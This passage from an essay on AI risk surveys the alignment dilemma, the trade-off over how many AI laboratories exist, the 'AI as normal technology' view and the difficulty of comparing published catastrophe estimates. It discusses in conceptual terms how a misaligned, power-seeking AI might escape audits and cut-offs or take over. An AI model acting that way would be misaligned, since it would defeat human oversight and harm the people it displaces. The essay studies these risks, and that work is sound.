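The second ending is an example of what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call the alignment dilemma. They consider AI that surpasses people at practically every kind of intellectual work and is powerful enough to dominate humanity. Such an AI may take control if it is misaligned. If it is aligned, it will pursue the goals of whoever commands it, and they doubt that anyone can be trusted with so much power. Sharing access might not help, because anyone who had it could try to subjugate the rest.

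They think the dilemma can be avoided in principle, because some alignment methods would not make misuse easier, but they argue that many current methods plausibly make it easier. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer when its users are honest, but it is also more useful to a tyrant. They recommend making models robust against manipulation and limiting what AI can do even if it is misaligned, and they consider good governance especially important.

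Their argument is strongest if one AI can dominate the world. If several countries and companies have systems of similar strength, and people still run the army and the power stations, the commander of one obedient AI has much less power. The danger from misuse therefore depends on how far ahead the leader is as well as how obedient the AI is.

That creates a second conflict, over the number of laboratories. In Gan's model of the race, fewer laboratories mean less danger, but each merger leaves fewer people in control. An example with invented numbers shows that an intermediate number of laboratories may be safest.

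| Developers | Chance of a disaster from racing | Chance that someone seizes power if there is no disaster | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 72% |
| 5 | 50% | 2% | 49% |

A pacing agreement might avoid the choice, since it could slow several developers without merging them. But someone would have to inspect their data centres and punish cheating. If one government did this alone, its leader would gain detailed knowledge of every developer's best models and a legal reason to shut down any developer that resisted. Inspectors who answered to several governments, or to a legislature as well as a president, would reduce that danger but might take longer to act.

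Restricting who may have powerful AI involves a similar trade-off. It keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but *AI as Normal Technology* warns that it also concentrates power and creates single points of failure. The essay favours resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without behaving like a separate species. They argue that AI's power depends on how people use it, not on intelligence alone, and that people can control it with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. This view conflicts with the technical account, which expects a sufficiently capable AI to escape such controls, and with social accounts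 in which AI must replace people because it is cheaper.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares its view with that of AI 2027 and explains why a middle ground is hard to find. AI 2027 forecasts that AI research will accelerate itself and transform the world within a few years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to change at their own pace, however good the models become.

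AI has improved very quickly since then, and they have adjusted their emphasis without giving up the main claim. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and said that institutions need serious reform. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They regard alignment as one defence among many and want resilience, now the most neglected, to become central.

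So far this view fits the economic data, which show neither mass unemployment nor widespread productivity gains. Better models alone would not disprove it, because it is a theory about slow adoption. But slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence of slow adoption at AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. The exception for self-improvement therefore covers the case that worries Christiano and the AI Futures Project most.

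Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that AI does not inherently favour automation. They say developers could put more effort into tools that help people work better, but don't because of economic incentives and the culture of computer science. This is a good reply to the claim that AI will inevitably replace workers, but a weaker one to the layoff model, in which firms automate because it is profitable rather than because the technology forces them to.

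Slow adoption is also a weaker objection to the social cases than to a sudden takeover. Social media is a normal technology, and it trapped many of its users. A society could take 40 years to hand its work to AI, with every hospital and court moving at its own pace, and still lose the ability to reverse the process if people didn't use that time to respond.

### Why the published probabilities cannot be ranked

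Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from a few per cent to more than 90 per cent, but they cover different outcomes and rest on different assumptions. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 per cent is for a takeover by power-seeking AI by 2070. Duvenaud's 70 to 80 per cent is for disastrous outcomes of any kind by 2100. Forethought's 23 per cent is for extreme concentration of power if superintelligence arrives and alignment works. MIRI's estimate of over 90 per cent is conditional on governments not intervening aggressively.

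In the 2021 exchange, Critch put the chance that at least two cultures would race each other into accidental extinction this century at 10 per cent or more. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Even these two estimates are for different outcomes, since people might survive a takeover. Critch also said that both estimates had fallen considerably over the previous three years.

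Whether a misaligned takeover or an extreme concentration of power is more likely depends partly on the chance that engineers solve alignment. Forethought's estimate is that aligned superintelligence has a 23 per cent chance of leading to extreme concentration. Suppose, with an invented figure, that misaligned superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of taking over. If engineers have an 80 per cent chance of solving alignment, the overall chance of a misaligned takeover is 10 per cent and that of extreme concentration is about 18 per cent. The two are equal when the chance of solving alignment is about 68 per cent. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks alignment is more likely than that to be solved should therefore worry more about who controls the AI than about misalignment.

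Adding estimates of technical and social risk together is no safer, because the total may include the same disaster twice. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah wrote that stories like Critch's and Christiano's need both a failure of alignment and a failure to coordinate, and that removing either would make them much less plausible. If each failure has a 50 per cent chance and the two are independent, the risk is 25 per cent. Solving either alignment or coordination would remove all of it. Counting it as both a 25 per cent technical risk and a 25 per cent social risk would wrongly suggest a total of 50 per cent.

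Sienicki and Sienicki give no overall probability. They distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and ask for separate evidence that a failure would start, spread, defeat the safeguards and rule out recovery. If extinction and permanent rule by a small group each had a 10 per cent chance of happening, people who disagree about which is worse would still rank the two risks differently.
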